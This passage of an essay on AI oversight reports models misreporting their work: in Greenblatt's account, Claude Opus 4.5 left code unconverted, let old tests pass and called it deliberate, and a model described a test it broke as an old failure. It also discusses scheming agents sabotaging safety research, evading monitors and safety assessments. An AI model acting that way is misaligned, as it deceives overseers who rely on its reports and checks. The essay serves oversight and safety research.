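If nobody can judge the work alone, non-experts or partial experts have to judge it with help. That help could come from debate, or from methods that combine the verdicts of specialists who each understand only part of a problem, such as the one in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025). The confirmation-bias studies suggest that simple forms of help won't be enough. Splitting a problem into smaller questions can leave some that are still hard to judge. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of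 whether an AI system is secretly working against its developers. One smaller question might be how much a particular experiment bears on the answer. Experts can disagree about that too, and a wrong answer could invalidate any safety assessment that relies on the experiment. Splitting is still useful if the smaller questions are easier to judge than the original one.

Research on non-experts is less urgent if experts can still follow AI work for many years, but it has to happen while they can. Sandwiching needs experts to mark the results, so the best time to find out which methods work is before anyone depends on those methods.

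### Relying on replication and reputation

Scientists already rely on much work that they couldn't check themselves. A biologist can use a statistical method without following its derivation, because statisticians have tested it and it has worked well for others. Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. A reader who can't follow a string theory textbook can still consider its authors' reputation and whether other physicists reviewed it. If that works for human science, reviewers may not need to understand every AI result either.

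For experiments, replication is a good reply to this view, because a second laboratory can repeat a measurement without understanding all the reasoning that led to it. The outcome then makes up for reviewers' missing expertise, though they have to wait for it. Replication helps less with theories and interpretations, because repeating an experiment doesn't settle what the result means.

Reputation is harder to rely on with AI systems. People would have to build a model's track record on work that they can check, then assume that the model is just as reliable on work that they can't. We usually have good evidence that human colleagues are trying to get things right, but a model trained on human approval may have learned to produce whatever reviewers accept. UK AISI warns that such training concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, and that these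 mistakes may not resemble human ones.

Replication and peer review also depend on people making different mistakes. Jacob Pfau made this point in a reply to *Alignment is not solved*, and posted the same reply in the discussion of *Scalable oversight at Resolution*. Human science corrects itself because separate groups err in different ways and criticise each other, whereas research done by one model, or by a few closely related ones, could contain the same error throughout. Three independent reviewers who each miss a flaw 20% of the time will all miss it in 0.8% of cases, but if they are copies that always miss the same things, they will all miss it in 20% of cases.

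Real models fall between those extremes. In the study of *Nature* papers, AI reviewers overlapped with each other far more than human reviewers did. Some of that overlap may come from several models finding the same real problem, which would be harmless. To learn how much a second model's approval is worth, researchers would have to measure how often models miss the same flaws, using work whose flaws are already known.

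## The view that missing feedback from outcomes matters most

Researchers can test whether reviewers catch flaws only once those flaws are known. Flaws in strategic advice can take years to show, and many never do. The case for treating this lack of feedback as the most important limit is that it makes the usual remedies, more time and more expertise, less effective. People become experts largely by finding out when they were wrong. Without that feedback, a panel of veterans given a month may judge a strategy little better than a newcomer given an afternoon.

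### When experience produces skill

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent his career running experiments that exposed flawed judgement, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under time pressure. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

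Kahneman and Klein concluded that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen. They call this high validity. It also requires long practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care units have both, and some could recognise a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. Someone who picks individual stocks has no such cues to learn, because the price already reflects whatever the public information could predict.

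Kahneman and Klein also cite an earlier review, which concluded that experience had produced real expertise in livestock judges, test pilots and accountants, but not in stockbrokers, personnel selectors or intelligence analysts. The work of this second group looks a lot more like strategic advice.

Experts can't easily tell which of their judgements they have the skill to make. A financial or intelligence analyst may get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements and become rightly confident about those. Feedback on the same analyst's long-term judgements is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous", so the analyst can be just as confident about them without having the skill. People also tend to be more confident when their information is coherent, even if it is flimsy. This is a problem for anyone evaluating a strategy memo from a language model, because coherent stories are what these models write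 most easily.

If experts can't learn under these conditions, a statistical formula might do better. Kahneman and Klein report a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, in which formulas were more accurate than professionals in 63, about as accurate in 65 and less accurate in eight. Formulas do better when cues are weak because they apply the cues consistently. But building a formula requires many similar cases with measurable results, and a company deciding whether to buy its main rival has few.

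### Political experts on a scorecard

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected 28,000 predictions about politics and economics from 284 political experts between 1984 and 2003, and compared them with what happened. Tetlock writes in the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* that the experts were often only slightly more accurate than chance and usually less accurate than simple extrapolation. In Knowledge at Wharton's interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he said that events the experts were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time.

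Many experts also learned little when an outcome did arrive. *Expert Political judgment*, Collins's notes on Tetlock's book, reports that after a surprise, experts who drew on many ideas changed their minds by about 59% as much as probability theory prescribed, while experts who saw everything through one big idea changed theirs by 19% as much. So late feedback is only part of the problem, and some of the error that seems to come from missing outcomes is due to bias.

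Kahneman and Klein's conclusion from Tetlock's results, that long-term political forecasting is impossible, now looks too strong. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) revisits forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would openly declare nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the following 5, 10 and 25 years.

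Each forecast's score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. Specialists in nuclear proliferation averaged 0.034, and the other forecasters averaged 0.057. When the specialists gave an event a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. On borders, there was no real difference between specialists (0.097) and the others (0.092).

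The proliferation result counts against the strongest version of this view. Specialists did better even though they could not yet have seen how any of their 25-year forecasts turned out, so knowledge improved their forecasts without feedback on that kind of question. The evidence is thin, though, because the study had four proliferation specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997, they gave quick best guesses, and only three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues offer the result as a reason to run better studies.

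Better studies will be slow, because a proper experiment on forecasts of ten years or more takes at least ten years to produce its first results, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out. Some forecasts will never get a score, because their wording was too vague or because, as Open Philanthropy notes, the agency that published the relevant figures may have stopped collecting them.

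Judgement is much easier to measure and improve when outcomes arrive quickly. A US intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015 that drew over a million forecasts on about 500 questions. Simple training exercises made people more accurate, and the best forecasters stayed good from one year to the next. The organisers could discover this only because the questions closed soon enough to be scored. But the training taught people how to reason about probabilities, so teaching can help as well as feedback.

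### How long it takes to recognise a good adviser

Suppose a company wants to know whether an adviser, human or AI, chooses between two options better than a coin flip. The adviser is in fact right 55% of the time. That is a useful edge because, if a right choice gains $10 million and a wrong one loses $10 million, the advice earns $1 million per decision on average.

The company wants no more than a 5% chance of seeing a difference where there is none (5% significance), and an 80% chance of noticing the edge if it is real (80% power). The number of decisions it needs is roughly:

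n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 780

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The 0.25 is the variance of a coin flip, and the 0.05 is the adviser's edge over 50%. Because the formula squares the edge, detecting an edge half as large takes four times as many decisions.

| How often the adviser is right | Decisions needed | Years, at ten decisions a year |
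|---|---|---|
| 55% | about 780 | 78 |
| 60% | about 200 | 20 |
| 70% | about 50 | 5 |

So a board could identify a brilliant adviser within one chief executive's tenure, but identifying a merely good one would take longer than anyone's career. The years in the table don't include the time needed to see how the last decisions turn out. By contrast, a programmer can run 780 tests on a coding model in a morning.

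An AI adviser has an advantage here, because the same model can advise a hundred companies at once, which gives 1,000 decisions a year if each company makes ten. But those decisions share a model, an economy and often an industry, so they tend to go right or wrong together. If every pair of results has a correlation of r, n decisions provide only as much information as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.01, the 1,000 decisions are equivalent to about 91 independent ones, and no number of decisions could be equivalent to more than 100. That isn't enough to recognise the 60% adviser, let alone the 55% one. The developer will probably also have replaced the model by the time the results are in.

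### Why advice is harder to score than a forecast

The calculation grants the company something it rarely has, which is a verdict of right or wrong on each decision. A forecast that sales will pass a certain level by June gets its verdict in June. Advice to enter a new market doesn't, because its value is a difference:

value of the advice = result of the option taken − result of the option rejected

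A company that follows strategic advice can't observe what would have happened if it hadn't. If it enters a market on an adviser's recommendation and makes $4 million, the advice was good if staying out would have made it $1 million, but bad if staying out would have made it $6 million. The company's accounts would look the same in both cases, and waiting another ten years wouldn't show which was true.

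Organisations can sometimes make up for missing feedback by comparing the outcomes of many similar decisions. A retailer can try a new price in a randomly chosen half of its towns, and a government can pilot a benefit in some districts first. This doesn't help much with decisions such as a merger or a war, which have few similar cases to compare.

In a more modest test using history, Tetlock's team informally asked colleagues which alternative versions of the previous 25 years seemed at least moderately plausible. The only candidate was an Iran with nuclear weapons. Rescoring the forecasts as if that had happened slightly increased the proliferation specialists' advantage, while supposing a nuclear war instead eliminated it. Such rescoring is a sensible check on whether a forecaster was merely lucky, but somebody has to judge which alternatives were plausible, and nobody gets feedback on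 that judgement either.

Advice can also change the events that would have tested it. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, then infected the next patient by not washing in between, so the hunches would have seemed very accurate. A good warning can instead prevent the event it predicts. If an adviser predicts a bank run and the government guarantees deposits in time, no run happens and the warning looks like a false alarm.

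*Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) mathematically models how someone who receives AI advice decides how much more research to do. In the model, more informative advice can lead to worse decisions if it discourages further research before it is accurate enough to replace it. The quality of the final decision then depends on the research the person skipped as well as on the adviser. The paper recommends recording what people look up after receiving advice, as well as what they choose.

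Evaluators who can't observe outcomes need a substitute. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), a study of advice on well-being, expert raters imagined someone following the advice for the next few months. Other evaluators compare AI judgments with those of experts. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) discusses a study by Doshi and colleagues in which pooled AI evaluations of business models were close to expert rankings, but cautions that agreeing with experts is different from succeeding. If the experts are as badly calibrated as the ones Tetlock studied, a model that agrees with them also repeats their mistakes.

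*From Checker to Forecaster* (2026) takes a more promising approach. A program with fixed rules ranks competing strategies and records a provisional forecast that nobody can verify yet. This at least leaves a record to score later, whereas most boards never keep one.

### Judging that a new AI system is safe to release

Missing feedback is a more serious problem when developers decide whether a new AI system is safe. A company that follows an adviser's mistaken advice may not discover the mistake for years, but it usually survives. Developers who release a dangerous system because they judged it safe could discover their mistake through a catastrophe.

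Bowkis and colleagues build their argument on this. They imagine developers using AI agents to research whether the next, more capable agent is safe. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't scheming, meaning that it isn't covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming either, so nobody is sabotaging anything. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

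1. To justify a release, the assessment has to show a low risk, and the estimate has to be well calibrated.
2. Producing it involves hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. Researchers can't safely test for scheming directly, so they rely on proxies such as honesty tests and readings of a model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge how much each proxy reveals about the real system and how to combine them all.
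3. Agents trained on human judgement will pick up its systematic errors on such tasks, and human reviewers will tend to miss them.
4. These errors will be harder to spot in AI research than in human research.
5. Repeated trial and error corrects most scientific mistakes eventually, but here the correction may come only after the release.

From this they conclude that agents must do these tasks well the first time, and that training them on human approval won't achieve it.

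The fifth premise makes this an argument about outcomes. Human science has often gone badly wrong and recovered. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that 19th-century physicists believed light travelled through. Physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905, but being wrong about it for decades did no serious harm.

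They give five reasons for the fourth premise:

- **Optimisation pressure:** training for human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones that they don't.
- **Alien mistakes:** an agent may slip up in ways no person would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so giving the test away to the model that is taking it.
- **Correlated research:** agents share weights, data and training methods, so their errors tend to coincide.
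- **Volume:** a larger pile of research contains more hidden connections between results, and reviewers have to hurry through it.
- **Arguments people can't follow:** a solution for very capable systems may use concepts that no human reviewer understands.

Reviewers struggle with the volume of material largely because they lack time, and with unintelligible arguments because they lack knowledge. Someone who thinks time or knowledge runs out first could therefore accept most of the paper. The lack of outcomes adds a further problem, because no later result exposes the errors that reviewers miss.

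Combining the evidence is a problem even if every study is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next agent isn't scheming. All ten assume the persona selection model, a theory of model behavior which roughly holds that training picks out one of the many characters a model has learned to imitate.

As an invented example, suppose researchers start with a 10% chance that the agent is scheming, and each paper's results are twice as likely if it isn't scheming. Treating the ten papers as independent cuts the chance of scheming to about 0.01%. Now suppose the shared theory still has a 10% chance of being wrong once the results are in, and the papers are no evidence either way if it is. The chance of scheming becomes 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 0.01%, or about 1%, roughly ninety times higher. Ten more papers that assume the same theory would leave it at about 1%.

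A good track record wouldn't quickly show that releases are safe, either. If every release carried a 14% chance of disaster, a developer would still have about a one in twenty chance of making twenty releases without one. This calculation also assumes the releases are alike, but each new system is supposed to be more capable than the last.

### Overselling where checking is hard

In Redwood Research's April 2026 post on apparent-success-seeking, Ryan Greenblatt found that models oversold their work mostly on large or difficult tasks, and on tasks that a program can't easily check. This is one reason to worry about unchecked work now. Asked to convert some code to a different way of running, Claude Opus 4.5 added new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because they tested the old code, and in its summary the model described the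 leftover code as a deliberate choice for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly, the model answered that it had not done the conversion.

Using a second model as a reviewer helped, but the first model's write-ups sometimes misled the reviewer, in a few cases even though Greenblatt had told it to look for exactly that kind of cheating. Greenblatt suspects that the cause is poor grading of hard-to-check work in training.

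This is one researcher's experience, mostly with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Greenblatt often ran them for long periods without supervision on unusual problems, and expected ordinary programmers to see the behaviour much less. Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that it would be greatly reduced on comparable tasks within a year, but thought it very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking is nearly as hard as doing the work.

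Replies in the discussion under the Redwood Research post were mostly sympathetic, with some pushback:

- An employee of an AI lab accepted that the problem was more common than they had thought, but called it less scary than the strategic deception that people once feared. On this account models are following bad habits, and they generally admit to the problem when asked, which makes it easier to detect and measure. Greenblatt agreed with much of this but wasn't sure that anyone would notice rare, serious cover-ups.
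- One user reported that Opus 4.7, which came out a few days later, was better at finishing the whole of a task.
- Another saw Opus 4.6 break a test several times a week and then describe the failure as an old one. That was ordinary coding, so overselling isn't confined to work that is hard to check.
- Wei Dai, a longstanding contributor to these debates, worried more about a model that tries honestly and simply isn't good enough. Its solutions would look right to people and to the model itself, and asking it directly would reveal nothing.

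Wei Dai's point seems most relevant to strategic advice. Greenblatt caught the overselling by reading closely, running the code or asking a blunt question. None of these methods would expose a sincere, well-argued strategy that is wrong.

### Whether the limit already binds

Clients lacked timely feedback from outcomes long before AI, but that isn't necessarily the main limit on judging AI advice now. With more time or knowledge, reviewers could probably still judge much of today's AI advice better. A memo can rest on a wrong figure, overlook a competitor or recommend something illegal, and a careful or knowledgeable reader can catch these problems without waiting for the outcome.

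Kahneman and Klein describe a quick way to find more such flaws, called a premortem. A team imagines that its plan has failed disastrously, and each member takes two minutes to write down why. The idea is that people think of more criticisms when they treat the failure as certain. If a premortem helps evaluators find more flaws in an AI system's plan, then something other than missing feedback from outcomes had kept them from finding those flaws.

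As models stop making the mistakes that careful readers catch, the remaining disagreements will be about how customers, rivals or foreign governments will react. Tetlock's results suggest that knowledge sometimes settles such disagreements, as with his proliferation specialists, but not always, as with his border specialists. Missing feedback from outcomes therefore already limits oversight on some strategic questions, and will limit it on more of them as the easier errors disappear.

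An experiment could replace some of this guesswork. Researchers could collect old strategic decisions whose results are known but obscure, and ask people to judge the advice behind them. Some judges would get an hour and some a week, and some would be specialists. If neither extra time nor expertise improved their verdicts, the missing outcome would be the main thing limiting them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest something similar for research, using finished projects whose results are too recent for a model to have learned in training. Such experiments would take months, rather than the decades needed to wait for outcomes, though they wouldn't show how the rejected options would have turned out.

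Releasing AI systems is different because developers still get feedback. Users find faults in a released model, and developers can fix some of them in the next version, as apparently happened with Opus 4.7. Bowkis and colleagues concede that many errors in AI research are still relatively easy to catch, and that current models often reveal misbehaviour by writing their intentions in their reasoning. The feedback disappears only when a system is capable enough that a mistaken release can't be undone. For releases, missing feedback could therefore be the last limit to arrive, and the case for working on it now is that nobody will be able to learn from the first failure.

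The research therefore has two deadlines. Tools for strategic advice, such as training on forecasts or process supervision, would be useful to evaluators today. Tools for safety assessments are needed before the first release that can't be undone, and researchers may not recognise that release beforehand.

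## The view that the order should not set research priorities

Even if the forecast is right about which limit evaluators will reach first in coding, science and strategic advice, a funder couldn't use it alone to decide what ten more researchers should work on. Companies may already be solving the problem that comes first. A later problem may take much longer to solve, or do far more damage if nobody solves it. Better training might also make models reliable at many kinds of work at once, which would make tools for any one kind less important.

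### What companies will pay for anyway

Software companies lose money while finished code waits for a reviewer, so they already buy and build tools to shorten the wait. A safety researcher who builds another such tool joins a large commercial effort and may only get a product released a few weeks sooner. The same person might achieve much more on a problem that hardly anyone studies.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. If each doubling of the number of people on a problem brings the same amount of progress, then:

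value of one more researcher ∝ importance × tractability ÷ people already working on it

Tractability is how much progress a given amount of effort brings. Suppose, for example, that 2,000 people work on code review tools and 50 work on making AI systems trustworthy at conceptual research, and that the two problems are equally tractable. Code review would have to be 40 times as important for one more researcher to do as much good there.

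Ryan Greenblatt, who found models overselling work that is hard to check, thinks something like this second problem is neglected. In the discussion under the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt wrote that the field puts, or at least used to put, too little effort into making AI systems better at conceptual work that is extremely hard to check.

Greenblatt guessed that about a third of the risk comes from scheming AI systems built while human researchers are still useful, and two thirds comes later, when AI systems would ideally have taken over the research. Greenblatt would still put about one and a half times as much effort into the earlier, smaller risk, because it is much harder to make the handover to AI systems go well. Another participant disagreed about tractability, replying that handover research offers plenty to try, such as building environments in which to train automated safety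 researchers.

The neglect argument also weakens the case for oversight research for science. Carlsmith points out that trouble judging AI output holds back every kind of valuable automation, so we should expect companies to work hard on the problem in physics and biology as well as in software. On this reasoning, firms that want to sell scientific results will provide much of the expert help that is urgent for science according to the forecast.

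Carlsmith acknowledges limits to this comfort. Mistakes in other fields may matter less, so companies could settle for checks that are too weak for safety research. AI systems might also speed up AI research well before they transform the rest of science, and commercial tools for judging science would then come too late. Some safety research may also be harder to evaluate than physics.

Competition widens the gap. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that every frontier company underinvests in safety because falling behind would hurt it too much. If so, companies will mostly fund the oversight that also improves their products. They will pay for a review tool that saves programmers' time, but perhaps not for one that looks for rare, serious errors or for sabotage, so even in code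 review some work may be neglected.

Customers also can't reward quality if they can't recognise it. A company that needs hundreds of decisions to tell whether an adviser does better than chance will probably buy whichever advice sounds best, so AI developers will have little commercial reason to make the advice right. The neglect argument is therefore strongest for strategic advice and for judgements about whether an AI system is safe, where feedback from outcomes is scarcest.

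### Working backwards from the harm

Colleagues can usually undo a programmer's bad merge within minutes, but if a developer wrongly judges a powerful AI system to be safe, the harm may be irreversible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes separate arguments that the company would probably prevent catastrophes from reversible threats and from irreversible ones.

Lead time matters too, because research that takes four years has to begin four years before anyone needs it. The invented example below combines arrival date, research time, cost and reversibility for three problems. One team works on one problem at a time, starting now, and harm builds up for each year that a solution is late:

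lasting harm = years late × harm per year × share of the harm that nobody can undo

| | Code review | Scientific results | Decisions to release AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem arrives | Now | Year 2 | Year 5 |
| Research needed | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |
| Harm per year without a solution | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Share nobody can undo | 10% | 40% | 100% |
| Lasting harm per year late | 1 | 4 | 100 |

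If the team takes the problems in order of arrival, it solves code review and science a year late and release decisions two years late. The lasting harm is 1 + 4 + 200 = 205. The next table compares this order with two others and shows what happens if release decisions become dangerous a year sooner.

| Order of research | Lasting harm if release decisions arrive in year 5 | Lasting harm if they arrive in year 4 |
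|---|---|---|
| Code, science, release | 205 | 305 |
| Code, release, science | 21 | 121 |
| Release, science, code | 23 | 23 |

With release decisions arriving in year 5, the best of the six possible orders is code, release, science. The team has one year to spare, enough for the short project on code review. Science comes last although it arrives second. If release decisions arrive in year 4, the team has no spare year, and the best order is the reverse of the order of arrival.

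The order can change again depending on how much of the harm people can undo. If they could undo 90% of the harm from a bad release, as they can with bad code, the best order in the year 5 case would be science, release, code.

The example leaves out a good reason for waiting, which is that researchers may not be able to do much useful work on a system that doesn't exist yet. Bowkis and colleagues concede that people can reliably test safety methods only on models weaker than humans, and that those methods may fail on stronger ones. If useful work on release decisions couldn't begin until year 2, the team would do best to start with science, even with the full irreversible harm counted in the table.

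The order also depends heavily on the figure of 100 for a bad release. Anyone can put release decisions near the top by making the harm large enough, and someone who doubts that AI systems could cause a catastrophe has no reason to accept the number. Researchers also work in parallel, and an engineer who builds good review tools may be no use on conceptual problems. The calculation is more useful for finding out what two people disagree about than for deciding what either of them should do.

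Fixing faulty code does not always undo the harm it caused, such as a leak of customer data. At an AI developer, code review may also help keep the models under control. Anthropic's report lists reviews of pull requests among its measures for blocking harmful actions by its own models. A model that got a flaw past those reviewers could weaken the software that monitors it. Code review at an AI company therefore deserves a higher rank than the table gives to code in general.

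### If training carries over to work that nobody can check

So far, each kind of work has needed its own research. Some people expect *generalisation* to replace much of this research, because models would learn from tasks that people can check and apply what they learned to tasks that people can't.

The OpenAI experiments in which a small model taught a larger one were tests of *weak-to-strong generalisation*, in which a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor and ends up outperforming it. A typical experiment has three steps:

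1. Researchers train a small model on correct answers, and it becomes the teacher.
2. The teacher labels new examples, making some mistakes, and the researchers train a larger model, the student, on those labels.
3. They train another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find the ceiling that the student could have reached with perfect supervision.

The usual score is called *performance gap recovered*:

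performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% of the answers right, the student 80% and the ceiling model 90%, the score is 20 ÷ 30, or two thirds. A student that copied all its teacher's mistakes would score zero. A student can do better because it may already be able to do the task, and then even faulty labels are enough to indicate which task the researchers mean.

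People could use the same idea to supervise models that know more than they do. Carlsmith imagines evaluators who can mark physics problems at difficulty levels one and two but not at level three. They train a model on level one and test it on level two. If it does well, they have some evidence about level three.

A commenter on the essay objected that this test can't distinguish a model that has learned good physics from one that has learned what looks good to the evaluators. Both would pass at level two, where the evaluators know enough to be hard to fool, but only the first would still be right at level three.

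Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects reinforcement learning to generalise broadly. In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he compared today's reinforcement learning with the early history of language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of literary text and did poorly on other kinds of writing. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and picked up abilities nobody had taught it. For example, it could continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, though not very well.

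Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is now going through the same change. Developers began with mathematics competitions, moved on to code and are adding many other tasks. They want models to generalise from these tasks, not to practise every possible skill. Amodei said models were already generalising substantially from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them. Amodei's remaining doubt was about work such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel, but Amodei was almost certain that a reliable path existed even there.

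Patel replied that if models really generalised, it shouldn't matter so much whether a task has a checkable answer. Amodei answered that in the unlucky outcome, models would master everything checkable and much of the rest, but not all of it.

Bowkis and colleagues cite this interview but disagree with it about what the progress so far shows. Models do write well, but people can usually tell good writing from bad, so developers can train on people's ratings. That would explain the improvement without any transfer from mathematics or code. Training on ratings wouldn't help with tasks on which people's judgement is systematically wrong.

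They also distinguish the *true task*, which developers want done, from a *training proxy*, a related task that is easier to train on. Suppose the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. A model could become excellent at the proxy and still have learned only what those tests measure. If the tests miss some kinds of dishonesty, the model's experiments may miss them too. Someone would have to evaluate the experiments to find out, but if people could do that reliably, they could have trained the model on the true task instead.

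Amodei and Bowkis et al. could both be right, because training may well carry over to uncheckable work without anyone being able to confirm that it has. The lack of confirmation hardly matters for a novel, since readers can decide whether they like it, but a safety assessment is much less useful if nobody knows whether to believe it.

A model's ability can also carry over to hard tasks without its honesty carrying over. Better results on those tasks wouldn't show that the model had stopped overselling its work on the ones it fails.

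Generalisation may therefore reduce the need for separate tools in coding, science and advice, but developers would still need a way to tell when it had failed. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that researchers could learn enough about how generalisation works to predict it, or get better at evaluating the true task, which is scalable oversight again. They also propose rehearsing the problem with older models, whose training data ends earlier, so more finished research is new to them. Researchers could train these models on various proxies and see which best prepares them for research problems whose answers are now known.

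### Starting with the safety research that people can judge

Carlsmith proposes an order based on how well people can judge each kind of research:

- In *number-go-up* research, people ask whether some measure improved. Much of the work that makes AI systems more capable is like this.
- In *normal science*, they ask whether the data fit a hypothesis or whether a proof is correct. Carlsmith includes physics, biology, mathematics and a lot of safety research here.
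- In *conceptual research*, neither experiments nor formal proofs can settle much, so people have to rely mainly on thinking about it. Philosophy and predictions about the far future are examples, and so is some safety research.

People have a good record of judging normal science but a much weaker record of reaching agreement in philosophy. Carlsmith would therefore automate empirical safety research first. Large numbers of automated researchers could then test and improve the methods used to evaluate everything else, such as scalable oversight, studies of generalisation, and ways of detecting scheming. Developers would then use the improved methods to automate conceptual safety research.

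This gives priority to research on judging empirical science because it speeds up the other research, a reason the forecast doesn't consider. Reviewers' time would also be under less pressure if, as Carlsmith suggests, the AI researchers carried on while people evaluated their output and stepped in only when they found a problem. Work wouldn't have to wait for approval the way code in a review queue does, but people would sometimes discover a mistake after other work had built on it.

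The plan's weak point is the line between empirical and conceptual work. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that searches another model for bad behaviour. The task looks empirical, but the agent has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the test and how to interpret what the model did. If those judgements are subtly wrong, the errors could end up in the methods people later use to evaluate conceptual research. Researchers could reduce this danger by trying each new method on problems with known answers before relying on it.

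Scheming would be harder to deal with, because an AI system that secretly opposed the project could sabotage the research or withhold its best ideas. Carlsmith accepts that people would then need much stricter evaluation. The plan may also lack the data and people it needs, because safety research is a young field with few examples of good work to train on and few experts to judge the results.

### How much time limited capabilities leave

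Carlsmith's sequence depends on a period in which AI systems can already do useful safety research but misjudging one of them would not yet be catastrophic. Recent reviews by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, suggest that Anthropic was still in such a period in mid-2026.

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. Their best guess in October was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and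 relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it can't establish how good the safeguards were.

If limited capabilities are the main reason to expect no catastrophe, that reason gets weaker as models become more capable. Developers would need better oversight to rely on instead before that reason no longer holds. The date by which they must be able to justify a release on other grounds therefore matters more than the forecast's first limit.

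METR had already relied on limited capabilities in a May review of a different danger, that Anthropic's models might automate research and development. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, based on evidence produced after Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't do such research in key fields. It would probably have disagreed on the evidence in the report alone. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still considered the risk from the July models low, but thought it plausible that these models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

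Anthropic may also find it harder to tell when the next threshold is near. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, the company's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, meaning models score too close to the maximum for the tests to show further progress.

Nobody knows how far off the dangerous level of capability is, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some evidence on how fast Anthropic's models are improving. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 times or three times the earlier one. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence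 that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily narrow that range.

If the dangerous level was two years away at the old rate, it would be about 18 months away at 1.3 times that rate, one year away at twice the rate and eight months away at three times the rate. In the worked example, bringing release decisions forward by one year moved code review from first to last in the best order of research.

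Faster AI research could also speed up safety research, which would recover some of that time. But the evidence for the speed-up is strongest on tasks that people can specify clearly and grade, and it is uncertain how far the gains extend to open-ended work. Carlsmith's sequence requires empirical safety research to benefit, and it probably does. Conceptual safety research, which perhaps has the longest lead time, may benefit much less.

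## Which limit coding, mathematics and research have met so far

By December 2026, people had reviewed enough AI-written code, mathematics and research to compare the forecast with events. In coding, Chen and Stratton found review queues inside companies, which fits the prediction that reviewers run out of time first. But companies could shorten those queues by trusting automatic tests and reading less code, so whether the prediction holds also depends on how much the tests miss.

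### Code that passes its tests

METR measured this in March 2026 with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, in which automated tests grade each solution. METR collected solutions from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and recruited four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Of these, 265 had passed the tests.

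The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged. They accepted 68% of these, so METR treated 68% as a full score. A model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

The tests were much better at identifying bad work than good work. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had rejected an acceptable solution to only one problem. Suppose 60 of 100 AI-written changes pass. Reviewers lose little by ignoring the other 40, but they must still read the 60 to find the 30 or so worth merging. Tests therefore save some review time without replacing review, which is roughly what the time pairing requires.

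The study alone can't show that reviewers are short of time, because METR paid its maintainers by the hour and the human-written solutions changed only about 17 lines on average. The reasons for rejection also suggest two other explanations for the gap between the test results and the maintainers' decisions.

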